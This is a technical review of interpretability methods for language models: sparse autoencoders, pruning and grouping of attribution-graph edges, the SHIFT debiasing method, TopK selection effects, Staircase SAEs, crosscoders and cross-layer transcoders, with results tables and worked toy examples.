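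But apparent refinement can also come from the SAEs. In the plural-subject example, both directions may already be in the residual stream before the layer. The upstream SAE may represent them with two features, and the downstream SAE may use a single feature for the combination. The diagram then shows a concept becoming more specific, even though only the dictionary has changed. The same could be true of the "evidence" features if layer 2 already contained the information about the context.

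### How to tell copying from refinement

An experimenter can test whether a downstream feature depends on what the layer adds or only on information already in the residual stream. The test sets the attention and MLP outputs between two SAEs to their average values and keeps the upstream residual stream as it was. A plural-subject feature that stays active is combining information that was already there, while one that switches off depends on something the layer added. If the strength of the plural signal is 3.0 before the layer and 3.2 after it, a copied feature will lose only a small part of its input, but if the signal grows from 3.0 to 6.0, the layer supplied half of it.

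The experimenter has to measure the downstream feature immediately after the layer, because later layers can partly restore removed information, as Laptev and colleagues note. The final choice of verb might therefore stay the same even if the layer's computation was important.

Retraining separates the other causes. Training new SAEs on the same model shows which edges depend on how the dictionaries happen to divide a concept. Individual features may change, so it is best to compare the total effect of all the plural features in one layer on those in the next. If that effect stays the same while the number of edges changes, the number depends more on the SAEs than on the model. Testing for interference that comes from the model requires retraining the model itself from another seed, as Olah and colleagues did with their toy networks, because the same directions may overlap again in new SAEs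 trained on the same model.

Two features can also fire on the same tokens but have different effects. Liu and Deng found features in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 that strongly influence attention in the next layer. Some affect which positions a token attends to, and others affect how much attention a token receives. At the median, removing a feature of the first kind changed the relevant attention at least 43 times as much as removing a similar feature active at the same position. For the second kind, the change was at least 9 times as large. If one plural feature helps attention heads find the subject and another directly promotes "are", merging them would remove edges but also hide that they do different things.

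## What dense connections do to an explanation

Researchers want circuits with few edges mainly because they expect them to be easier for people to understand, which is the reason Fillingham and colleagues give for why sparse connections matter. The argument is that a feature's role in a computation consists of what activates it and what it affects, and that a person can follow only a few of these influences at once. If a plural-noun feature has 300 inputs, a reader won't learn from a list of them why the feature is active, even if every entry is correct.

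People can often label a feature from the texts that activate it, without knowing any of its connections. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025), an Anthropic study of attribution graphs, reports that this was easiest in early layers, where many features respond to particular tokens, and in late layers, where many promote particular tokens. Features in the middle layers were more abstract, and the researchers sometimes used their connections to label them. Connections can also help correct labels based on texts alone. When the researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers, they thought one feature represented any sum ending in 5, but it represented only a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. The inputs help to distinguish the two, because a feature for any sum ending in 5 also receives input from features for 7 + 8.

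A long list of inputs can still be easy to follow. If five of a feature's 300 inputs supply 90% of the total, a reader can concentrate on those five. If all 300 contribute equally but all detect plural nouns, one phrase describes them. Density is a serious obstacle when there are many inputs with similar strengths and different meanings.

Dense connections multiply the routes through a circuit. If each of six layers has one feature for plurals, there is one route from the first layer to the last. If each layer has three, and each feature is linked to all three in the next layer, there are 45 edges and 3⁶ = 729 routes. Anyone explaining the circuit by following a signal step by step has to choose among these routes or summarise them.

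Real graphs are much larger. Ameisen and colleagues report that the graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. Their pruning typically keeps about one edge in 500, which often leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. A graph with 300 nodes and 30,000 edges averages 100 inputs per node. They consider graphs of this size too much to interpret all at once, which is plausible, but neither they nor Fillingham and colleagues measured how understanding declines as edges are added. A study could measure this by giving people graphs of different densities and asking them to predict the result of an intervention.

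### Weak edges add up

The simplest way to make a dense graph readable is to hide its weakest edges, but together these can matter more than the edges that remain. Suppose a feature has one incoming edge with a weight of 0.30 and 40 with a weight of 0.008 each. A threshold of 0.01 hides the 40 weaker edges, even though their weights add up to 0.32.

The diagram can also give the wrong sign for a feature's total input. If all 40 weak edges are negative, the total is −0.02, but the diagram shows only a single strong positive input. If half are positive and half negative, they cancel, so hiding them does not change the total. A diagram could distinguish these cases by showing the total weight of each feature's hidden edges.

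Ameisen and colleagues prune by share of influence instead of using a fixed cut-off. They take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the inputs to each node so that they sum to 1. If $A$ is the matrix of these rescaled weights, the influence of every node on every other is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I,$$

where $A$ covers direct edges, $A^2$ covers routes with two edges, and so on. They keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. They describe these thresholds as arbitrary.

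In the example, a 98% rule applied to that one feature would keep the strong edge and 39 of the 40 weak ones. The omitted edge would carry negligible influence, but the feature would still have 40 inputs. When influence is spread over many weak edges, a small graph can't account for nearly all of it.

Removing nodes involves a similar trade-off. For one prompt that asks for an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues give these figures:

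| Share of influence kept when pruning nodes | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness here is the share of the nodes' input that comes from features and tokens still in the graph, with the most influential nodes counting most. Its ideal value is 1, and it differs from the completeness measure that Marks and colleagues use. At 55 nodes, which a person could label in a reasonable time, 30% of the weighted input comes from pruned nodes or from errors in the sparse replacement for the model's MLPs.

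### Grouping features into supernodes

Another response to density is to combine features with the same role into a supernode. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with an 18-layer model that completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features are active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different cases and contexts. For this prompt, only the word's first letter, D, matters, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes. Drawing them as one node simplifies the graph without losing anything relevant to the acronym.

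To test these groups of features, called supernodes, the researchers set every feature in one supernode to the negative of its normal value and measured the effect on the others. Inhibiting the features for a word weakened the features for its first letter, as the graph predicted. Inhibiting either the "Digital" or the "Analytics" supernode weakened the one that promotes "DA" followed by another letter.

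The results for addition were similar but less consistent. Claude 3.5 Haiku normally answers 95 to 36 + 59. When the experimenters suppressed the group of features for a number ending in 6, it answered 98, which ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. The tens digit stayed the same, consistent with a separate group of features that estimates the sum's size. Suppressing the group for a number ending in 9 should then have produced 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

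These tests support the claim that a group has a certain effect as a whole, but not that its members do the same thing, because the experimenters changed all the members together and mainly checked the direction of the effects. They also usually chose the range of layers where the intervention had the largest effect. In a graph about Michael Jordan, one supernode includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to the basketball player. Ameisen and colleagues did not measure how coherent their groups are and left this for readers to judge.

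A supernode's label can also suggest more consistency between prompts than there is. The researchers wrote 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but found none. A supernode labelled "say 'during'" would therefore contain different features on different prompts, which makes it hard to establish that the model uses the same mechanism each time. The researchers acknowledge that grouping features by hand takes a lot of work and probably loses information.

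Simplifying a dense graph can hide the order of steps. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer had a path of length seven made entirely of Copenhagen features. Cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to all later layers, reduced these to features in layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it doesn't show that Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature and that the two kinds then reinforced each other, as the longer graph did. Someone who merged all the Copenhagen features into one supernode could still draw arrows to and from Denmark, but the arrows wouldn't show the order of the steps.

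Automatic grouping would save work and make the grouping choices easier to repeat. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features by their output directions and by their connections, but no method produced all the groups they needed. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (Uddin, Alam and Pasha, 2026) uses spectral clustering, which divides a graph into groups with little edge weight between them. This puts densely linked features together and hides the links among them, whether the features are near-duplicates or successive steps of a computation.

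Uddin and colleagues report that circuits of 49 to 347 nodes preserved 91% of the models' performance on modular arithmetic. That figure measures how well the nodes were chosen, not whether the groups make sense. They warn that their validation is partly circular because it relies on the same kind of ablation that found the circuits. They also warn that people may be unable to interpret circuits of more than several hundred nodes.

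### Uses that need only the nodes

Some uses of a circuit don't require following its edges. The best example is SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming), which Marks and colleagues use to stop a classifier from relying on the wrong information. A person reads the label of every feature in the classifier's circuit and removes the features that should not matter for the task.

"Sparse Feature Circuits: Discovering and Editing Interpretable Causal Graphs in Language Models" tested SHIFT on Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies labelled by profession and gender. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier could get every answer right by recognising gender alone. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. A classifier that ignores gender should do equally well on all four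 groups.

Marks and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M and another on those of Gemma-2-2B. They then computed a circuit for each classifier, using zero as the patch value. The Pythia circuit had 67 features and the Gemma circuit had 46. For every feature, the researchers looked at the texts that activated it most and the output tokens it promoted. They judged 55 of the Pythia features and 43 of the Gemma features irrelevant to profession, including some that promote words associated with women, and set them to zero. In an optional last step, they retrained the classifier on the same biased training set with those features still set to zero.

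The table gives percentage accuracy on the balanced test set. Gender accuracy is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, so the ideal is 50. The worst group is the one of the four with the lowest profession accuracy.

| Method | Profession: Pythia | Profession: Gemma | Gender: Pythia | Gender: Gemma | Worst group: Pythia | Worst group: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 67.7 | 87.4 | 81.9 | 24.4 | 18.2 |
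| Random features removed | 61.8 | 67.3 | 87.5 | 82.3 | 24.4 | 18.0 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 76.0 | 54.0 | 51.5 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 95.0 | 52.0 | 52.4 | 89.0 | 92.9 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 90.2 | 60.1 | 50.1 | 67.7 | 86.7 |
| Features chosen using balanced data | 88.5 | 80.8 | 54.3 | 53.7 | 62.9 | 56.7 |
| Neurons chosen using balanced data | 75.5 | 65.1 | 73.2 | 84.3 | 41.5 | 5.6 |
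| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 95.0 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 91.9 | 93.1 |

SHIFT with retraining nearly matched a classifier trained on balanced data, although it used no biographies that separate gender from profession. In Gemma, removing the features also made the classifier worse at recognising professions, and retraining fixed this without bringing the bias back. SHIFT with retraining did better than concept bottleneck probing in both models, though in Gemma it did worse before retraining. Concept bottleneck probing trains a classifier on how closely each text matches a list of named concepts.

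SHIFT worked with features but not with neurons. Marks and colleagues abandoned a neuron version because they couldn't interpret the neurons. Even when they used the balanced data to choose which neurons to remove, the results were much worse, because the neurons that carried gender information also helped to identify professions.

The control with random features is weak because most features in a dictionary have nothing to do with the classifier. A random choice of 55 from the 67 circuit features would be a stricter test, but it would share at least 43 features with the researchers' choice. In practice, the researchers had to judge which features to keep, 12 in Pythia and three in Gemma.

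SHIFT uses the circuit as a list of important features. The researchers judged each feature by the texts that activate it and the output tokens it affects, so the number of edges in the circuit would not have affected the result. This is a strong argument against the claim that dense circuits are useless.

The reply works only when people can recognise the unwanted information from individual features. Gender is an easy case because features for "she" and "her" are easy to recognise. A feature labelled "nursing" might look relevant but be active partly because of a gender signal earlier in the model. A person can remove the earlier feature if the circuit contains it. But if that feature fell below the node threshold, or the signal was part of an SAE error, its effect on "nursing" would be hard to find without examining the inputs to "nursing". Edges are also needed to explain how a model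 gets from one step to the next, as in the addition example.

### Whether the edges are right

A short list of inputs is useful only if it is accurate. Hanna and colleagues describe gradient-based estimates like those in sparse feature circuits as faster but less accurate than ablating every feature. The edges in attribution graphs are exact only while attention and normalisation stay frozen, so changing a feature in the model may have different effects than the edges indicate.

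Ameisen and colleagues checked the graph's estimates of influence by ablating one feature and measuring the effect on a later one. The estimates had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. In another test, they changed activations in both the model and the simplified version that the graph describes. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

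Most feature circuit graphs include only features that are active before the intervention. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for known people and facts suppress a group of "can't answer" features. A graph for a prompt about a famous person leaves out the "can't answer" features because they are inactive, even though their inactivity helps explain why the model answers.

Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, shows how much this omission can matter when the graph uses TopK SAEs. These SAEs keep only the *k* features that the encoder scores highest, so a small change in the scores can switch one feature off and another on.

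In a toy example, an SAE with *k* = 2 has three features, A, B and C, with scores of 5.0, 1.2 and 1.1. It keeps the two highest, A and B. An experimenter then switches off a feature in the previous layer, which lowers B's score to 1.0 and leaves the other two unchanged. C now scores higher than B, so the SAE keeps A and C.

| | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the intervention | 5.0 | 1.2 | 0 |
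| After the intervention | 5.0 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Standard graph's prediction | 5.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Margin graph's prediction | 5.0 | 0 | 1.1 |

The standard graph holds the set of selected features fixed, so it predicts a small drop in B and misses C. Li's alternative, the *margin graph*, adds the predicted changes to all the features' scores and then selects the top *k* again. A feature's margin is how far its score must move before it enters or leaves the selection.

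Li switched off individual features in five public pairs of TopK SAEs for neighbouring layers of Pythia models. Depending on the pair, this changed which features the next layer's SAE selected in 74% to 89% of cases. When it did, the features that entered or left the selection accounted for an average of 73% to 84% of the squared change in activation values. Reducing a feature's activation by only 10% changed the selection in 19% to 25% of cases.

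The table gives the median error of each graph's predictions when Li switched off one feature. An error of 0 is perfect, and predicting no change gives an error of 1. In the toy example, the standard graph has an error of 0.91.

| SAE pair | Standard graph | Margin graph |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, layers 3 and 4 | 0.739 | 0.121 |
| Pythia-70M, layers 1 and 2 | 0.803 | 0.073 |
| Pythia-70M, layers 4 and 5 | 0.784 | 0.106 |
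| Pythia-160M, layers 6 and 7 | 0.774 | 0.032 |
| Pythia-70M (deduplicated data), layers 3 and 4 | 0.794 | 0.128 |
| The same model and layers, with ReLU SAEs | 0.075 | 0.022 |

The last row matters for the agreement circuits. Marks and colleagues used ReLU SAEs for Pythia-70M, and a ReLU feature switches on gradually from zero instead of jumping to a substantial value, so this problem should affect their Pythia circuits much less. Their SAEs for Gemma-2-2B use JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own threshold and makes the feature's value jump when its score crosses that threshold. Li's method extends to JumpReLU SAEs, but the measurements don't include any.

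The margin graph also becomes less accurate as an experimenter changes more features at once, as in tests of supernodes. When Li switched off all 16 active features in layer 3 of Pythia-70M, the margin graph's error was 0.670, slightly worse than the standard graph's 0.631. It is also slower than rerunning the relevant part of the model, taking 10.3 milliseconds rather than 2.93 for 48 interventions at one token position on an A100 processor. The margin graph is mainly useful for showing where the standard graph's errors come from.

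### Predicting the features but not the verb

Better predictions of the features did not lead to better predictions of the model's output. Li tested this on subject-verb agreement, using the Pythia-70M pair for layers 3 and 4. To predict how much each intervention in layer 3 changed the model's preference for the correct verb, Li inserted the predicted feature values at layer 4, kept the SAE error from before the intervention and ran the rest of the model. Over 4,893 interventions, the average error was 0.146 for the standard graph and 0.285 for the margin graph. The margin graph did worse than predicting no change, which gave an error of 0.237.

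The toy example shows how this can happen. Suppose the three features have perpendicular unit directions, and the activation before the intervention is 5.0 of A, 1.2 of B and 1.1 of C. The SAE keeps A and B, so the 1.1 of C becomes SAE error. After the intervention, B falls to 1.0 while A and C stay the same. The SAE now keeps A and C, and the 1.0 of B becomes the error. The activation has moved by only 0.2, but in the SAE's description of it, B has dropped from 1.2 to 0 and C has risen from 0 to 1.1.

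If we add the old error to the predicted features, as Li did, the margin graph's correct feature values give 5.0 of A, none of B and 2.2 of C, because C appears in both the features and the error. The standard graph's incorrect values give 5.0 of A, 1.0 of B and 1.1 of C, which is exactly the right activation.

Li's measurements fit this explanation. At the median, the change represented by the entering and leaving features was 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the change in the model's own activation, and a change in the SAE error cancelled the excess. The entering features accounted for only 8% of the intervention's effect on the verb preference. Many of the features that switch on or off therefore reflect a change in how the SAE describes an activation more than a change in what the model computes. An edge can correctly predict that a feature will switch on and still mislead readers about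 what the model computes. Li tested only one task and one pair of SAEs, which does not settle which graph would find better circuits.

### Graphs from different training seeds

The choice of active features also affects whether two sets of SAEs produce the same graph. Li trained SAEs for layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M with six random seeds. Only 20% of the feature directions from one seed closely matched a single direction from another, so Li expressed each feature as a combination of several features from the other seed.

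These combinations reproduced 85% of the first seed's graph, measured by the squared size of its edges, when all the second seed's features were available. When Li kept only the features active in the second seed, the figure fell to 47%. Most of the drop came from features just below the cut-off for being active. Adding back the 10% of inactive features closest to the cut-off recovered 73% of the drop, while adding back a random 10% recovered 11%.

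Two SAEs can capture much of the same structure but produce different graphs, because small differences in score determine which features appear. Including the features that just missed the cutoff makes the graphs more alike but also much larger. Each of Li's SAEs has 16,384 features and keeps 32 of them at each token position, so adding back 10% of the inactive ones adds about 1,600 features per position.

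## Sharing features across layers

If several layers each learn their own copy of a plural-noun feature, they can be made to share one instead. Staircase SAEs give each layer the features of all earlier layers plus some new ones. Crosscoders use one dictionary of features for many layers. Cross-layer transcoders compute a feature at one layer and add its effects to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

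In an earlier example, six layers had three overlapping plural features each, with 45 links between neighbouring layers. The table shows the best-case effect of each design on this chain.

| Design | Plural nodes | Links among them |
|---|---|---|
| Separate SAEs | 18 | 45 |
| Staircase SAEs that share three plural features | 18 | 45 |
| Staircase SAEs that share one plural feature | 6 | 5 |
| Crosscoder with one plural feature | 1 | 0 |
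| Cross-layer transcoder with three plural features in the first layer | 3 | 0 |
| Cross-layer transcoder with one plural feature in the first layer | 1 | 0 |

A Staircase feature has a separate value in each layer, so it remains a chain of nodes. The three transcoder features have no links to one another because they all take their input from the same layer. Each can still link to the same verb features.

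### Staircase SAEs

In the Staircase SAEs of Fillingham and colleagues, all layers draw on one long list of features. If each layer adds 512 features, the first SAE uses the first 512, the second uses the first 1,024, and so on. A shared feature has the same encoder and decoder directions in every layer that uses it, but each layer has its own biases. If a feature is useless in layer 3, training can give it a large negative encoder bias there, which switches it off without affecting other layers. The extra biases add only about 1.5% to the parameter count.

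More than half of the active features at a given layer came from earlier layers, even though the training loss doesn't reward reuse. Fillingham and colleagues also tried a version in which later layers could use the earlier features but not adjust them. The later layers barely used those features, and this version did worse than ordinary SAEs. Sharing worked only when training could fit the features to several layers at once, so features learned for one layer alone seem to have been of little use to the next.

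Fillingham and colleagues tested whether sharing reduces connections by comparing Staircase SAEs with ordinary TopK SAEs on SCALAR, their score for how much the output changes as an experimenter cuts edges. They tested pairs of SAEs on either side of a whole transformer block (attention and MLP) or of a feedforward block (the MLP and the residual connection around it). The published totals for the toy model are wrong because they add scores listed in units of 10,000 to scores listed in units of 100,000 without converting them. The table also gives the corrected totals.

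| Test | Relative score, published | Relative score, corrected | Absolute score, published | Absolute score, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy model, transformer blocks | 63.15% better | 72% better | 29.46% worse | 64% worse |
| Toy model, feedforward blocks | 59.67% better | 52% better | 19.24% better | 3% better |
| GPT-2 Small, feedforward blocks | 38.7% better | 38.7% better | 22.6% worse | 22.6% worse |

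The two scores disagree because Staircase SAEs have larger dictionaries, and extra possible edges improve the relative score even if the model needs just as many edges as before. The effect is largest for transformer blocks, where the dictionaries grow with every layer:

| Transformer block | Possible edges, compared with ordinary SAEs | Relative improvement if the absolute score did not change | Actual relative improvement | Actual absolute change |
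|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 times | 50% | 53% | 7% better |
| Second | 6 times | 83% | 73% | 65% worse |
| Third | 12 times | 92% | 83% | 107% worse |
| Fourth | 20 times | 95% | 89% | 126% worse |

In the toy model, only the first block improved more than the larger dictionary alone would explain. For feedforward blocks, Staircase pairs have exactly twice as many possible edges, so an unchanged absolute score would count as a 50% improvement. The corrected improvement is barely above 50% in the toy model and below it in GPT-2 Small, although the GPT-2 Small test covered only three layers and three prompts.

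Fillingham and colleagues consider the relative score fairer because Staircase SAEs allow more connections. But the absolute number of edges matters more to someone reading a circuit, so these results give little evidence that Staircase SAEs produce sparser circuits. Comparing Staircase SAEs with ordinary SAEs of the same width would be more informative. Fillingham and colleagues trained wider SAEs to compare reconstruction but don't report SCALAR scores for those SAEs.

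Staircase SAEs have other advantages. With about the same number of parameters, they damaged the toy model's predictions less than ordinary SAEs did. Sharing didn't noticeably harm the features. In a blinded comparison of 1,000 features of each kind from layer 7 of GPT-2 Small, human evaluators preferred the ordinary feature 348 times and the Staircase feature 342 times, and had no preference 310 times. A shared plural feature would make copying easy to spot, because the feature would have the same number in each layer. Software could then hide the copying edges or draw the chain as one node.

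### Crosscoders

A Staircase feature has to keep the same direction in every layer. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, an Anthropic research note, dropped that requirement. A crosscoder takes the activations $x_\ell$ of many layers and computes a single list of feature values,

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_\ell W_E^\ell x_\ell + b\Big), \qquad \hat{x}_\ell = W_D^\ell f + b_\ell,$$

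then uses that list to reconstruct every layer. Each layer has its own encoder matrix $W_E^\ell$ and decoder matrix $W_D^\ell$, so a plural feature can point in one direction in layer 2 and another in layer 5. Features count as the same if they are active on the same text, even if their directions differ.

Lindsey and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a hypothetical circuit that spans five layers. Two features are present in all five, and the model combines them into a third, which is present in the last three. Separate SAEs for each layer would need 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 features, and most of the links between them would only connect a feature to itself in the next layer. A crosscoder would need three features, with two links into the third.

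A crosscoder trained on all the residual stream layers of an 18-layer model had a substantially lower loss than separate SAEs with the same total number of features. This suggests that the layers contain a lot of repeated structure. But the crosscoder needed about twice as much computation as the SAEs to reach the same loss. Most of its features were strongest in one layer and faded gradually in the layers before and after.

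The directions of these features were more stable across layers than chance would predict, but still drifted substantially. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the residual stream does not carry the features unchanged. In a separate experiment, MLPs appeared to pass on many features along a different direction. This would limit how well a Staircase SAE could represent a plural feature across many layers, since it has only one direction available for that feature.

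A crosscoder is a poor basis for a causal graph, however. The value of its plural feature depends on every layer, including the last, so the feature can't cause anything that happens between the first layer and the last. Merging the chain also hides which layer first detected the plural. A variant that reads a single layer and reconstructs that layer and all later ones avoids the first problem, but it needed a dictionary three to four times as large to match the full crosscoder. Lindsey and colleagues warned that even this variant's causal account would probably differ from the model's actual mechanism.

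Crosscoder features may also span fewer layers than they appear to. In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) trained standard crosscoders on eight layers of GPT-2 Small, two Pythia models and Gemma-2-2B. Judged by the sizes of their decoder vectors, the features were spread almost evenly, over the equivalent of more than seven layers. They then set one layer's activations to zero at the crosscoder's input and measured how much each feature's value changed. By this measure, the average feature depended on only about two layers. Many features that depended on few layers detected simple patterns such as digits, while those that depended on more tended to represent concepts such as US states.

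This makes decoder sizes weak evidence that a feature is shared across layers. The features may still describe more than two layers, because if the same plural signal is present in all eight, reading it from one layer is enough to detect it.

Demou and colleagues propose a crosscoder whose feature weights come from a set of patterns shared across layers. During training, they hide random layers from the encoder but still require the crosscoder to reconstruct them, which penalises features that depend on one layer. This roughly doubled the average number of layers a feature depended on and reduced the reconstruction error by 25% to 50%. The design doesn't show which layer computed a feature.

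### Transcoders

SAEs and crosscoders describe activations, so analyzing an edge that passes through an MLP still requires accounting for the MLP's neurons. An SAE feature is usually a combination of very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, and the effect of one feature on another can change with every input. To avoid this, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) replaced the MLP with a transcoder, a wider but sparsely active network that predicts the MLP's output from its input. The link between features in two transcoders then contains a fixed part, the virtual weight, which doesn't depend on the neurons between them.

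With a separate transcoder for each layer, features for the same concept can still appear in every layer. One reason may be that the model has to keep strengthening a signal to preserve it. In many models, the residual stream vector grows much longer from layer to layer, and each sublayer rescales it before using it. If a signal that a noun is plural has a strength of 3 while the vector's length doubles from 30 to 60, the signal is half as strong after rescaling unless a later layer adds to it. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that such amplification explains some of the repeated features in their graphs.

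Their cross-layer transcoder can represent the whole process with one feature. A feature at layer $\ell$ takes its input from the residual stream at that layer but has a separate decoder vector for the MLP output of each layer from $\ell$ onwards. The predicted output of the MLP at layer $\ell$ is therefore a sum over all the features up to that point:

$$\hat{y}_\ell = \sum_{k \le \ell} W_D^{k \to \ell}\, a_k,$$

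where $a_k$ contains the values of the features at layer $k$. Training minimises the error in all layers at once, plus a sparsity penalty. The same plural feature can thus supply the original signal at layer 1 and the later additions that strengthen it.

Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million features on an 18-layer model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had an average of 88 active features per token and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had an average of 235 and an error of about 21.7%. When the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model replaced all the MLPs, the model's most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of prompts. The researchers used only prompts that the original model answered correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so the test left out the easiest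 cases.

### Attribution graphs

A model that changes half of its answers is too inaccurate to explain individual prompts directly. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a separate *local replacement model* for each prompt and add the transcoder's errors back in as constants. This model reproduces the original's output exactly, but the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that it does so because the error nodes supply whatever the transcoder misses.

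The local replacement model also makes the edges exactly linear, by dealing with each nonlinear part of the transformer:

- **MLPs.** The transcoder's features replace the neurons, so no edge has to pass through an MLP.
- **Attention.** A head's attention weights depend on its input in a complicated way. Once the researchers fix the weights at their values for the prompt, the head only copies information between positions in fixed proportions.
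- **Normalisation.** The model rescales a vector by dividing it by a measure of its size. With that divisor fixed, the step is multiplication by a constant.

The only nonlinearity left is each feature's own activation threshold. The edge from feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} e_t \cdot J_\ell\, v_s^\ell.$$

Here $a_s$ is the value of $s$, $v_s^\ell$ is the vector it adds to the MLP output of layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the direction $t$'s encoder responds to. The matrix $J_\ell$ describes how the residual stream and the frozen attention heads carry that vector to $t$.

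Suppose a plural feature in layer 1 has a value of 4.0 on "parents", and a feature in layer 4 at the same position promotes "are". The plural feature writes to layers 1, 2 and 3, and each unit of it contributes 0.10, 0.15 and 0.05 to the later feature through these layers, or 0.30 in total. The edge between the two features therefore has a weight of 4.0 × 0.30 = 1.2. If all the other edges into the later feature add up to −0.3, its total input is 0.9. The incoming edges of any feature add up exactly to its input, unlike the estimated edges in a sparse feature circuit.

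The number 1.2 also combines what happened in three layers. With separate transcoders, the graph might have shown a plural feature in each layer.

Freezing attention also means that the graph doesn't show why the model attended to a particular word. Ameisen and colleagues give the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model continues with "Sally". The graph shows that features for the earlier "Sally" promote this output, but not that the model attended to that word because it came after "Aunt".

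Even a cross-layer transcoder doesn't eliminate dense connections or features with similar roles. Graphs built with one still need pruning, which removes about nine in ten nodes with the default settings, and the researchers still group similar features into supernodes by hand.

### Comparing cross-layer and per-layer transcoders

Ameisen and colleagues compared both designs on the 18-layer model, with 10 million features in each. On one prompt, an analogy about capital cities, the average path from the prompt to the output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the separate ones. On another prompt, they compared two measures of how much influence avoids the unexplained errors:

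| | Completeness score | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Separate transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The completeness score, also used for the pruned acronym graphs, measures each step separately. The replacement score measures how much of the influence on the output starts at the prompt rather than at an error along the way, so it favours short paths. If 80% of the input is explained at every step, two-step paths keep 64% of the influence, but four-step paths keep only 41%. The completeness scores are almost equal here, so much of the gap in replacement scores probably comes from shorter paths. Whether the shorter paths are an improvement depends on whether the missing steps were redundant.

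Later work supports the method's usefulness more clearly than the advantage of merging features across layers. According to Neuronpedia, several groups have re-implemented attribution graphs, some with separate transcoders and some with cross-layer ones, and reproduced many of the original findings. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open-source library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports replacement scores of about 0.8 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) compared separate and cross-layer transcoders directly in an image model and found that they performed very similarly when they replaced the MLPs. Both did well in late layers and poorly when they replaced every layer for all parts of the image.

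In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared only cross-layer designs, on Qwen3-8B. Instead of giving each of the 36 layers 10 active features per token, their method chooses the 360 strongest across all layers. This raised the average replacement score over 100 prompts from 0.577 to 0.617. A cross-layer transcoder with JumpReLU scored 0.589, higher than the fixed allocation, even though its reconstruction was clearly worse (it left 32% of the variance unexplained, compared with 28%). It had 452 active features per token, and Zhuo and colleagues attribute its score to the extra paths these provide. A higher replacement score therefore doesn't always mean that the transcoder predicts the MLPs more accurately.

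### When merging skips a real step

Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, argue that cross-layer transcoders can merge steps that are not copies. They set the weights of a small network by hand, so they knew its mechanism. The network takes four inputs, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, each 1 or −1, and determines whether both *a* ≠ *b* and *c* ≠ *d*.

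The first layer has four neurons. Two of them compute ReLU(*a* − *b* − 1) and ReLU(*b* − *a* − 1), so exactly one of them equals 1 if *a* and *b* differ, and both are 0 otherwise. The other two do the same for *c* and *d*. The second layer has one neuron, which adds up these four results, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU. Its output is 1 if *a* differs from *b* and *c* differs from *d*, and 0 otherwise.

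A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers perfectly, but it used eight features in the first layer and none in the second. Four of these features each activated on one of the four input combinations with a positive answer and wrote the answer directly to the second layer's output. The resulting graph merges the network's two steps into one. Separate transcoders kept both steps, and the second step took its input only from the first layer's results.

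The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut. In the loss that Ameisen and colleagues use, the penalty depends on the length of all of a feature's decoder vectors joined into one. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers has a joined length of √4 = 2, while four separate features would have a total length of 4. This difference encourages the transcoder to merge repeated plural features, but it encourages merging just as much when the later layers compute something new. TopK encourages merging even more, because a feature counts once no matter how many layers it writes to.

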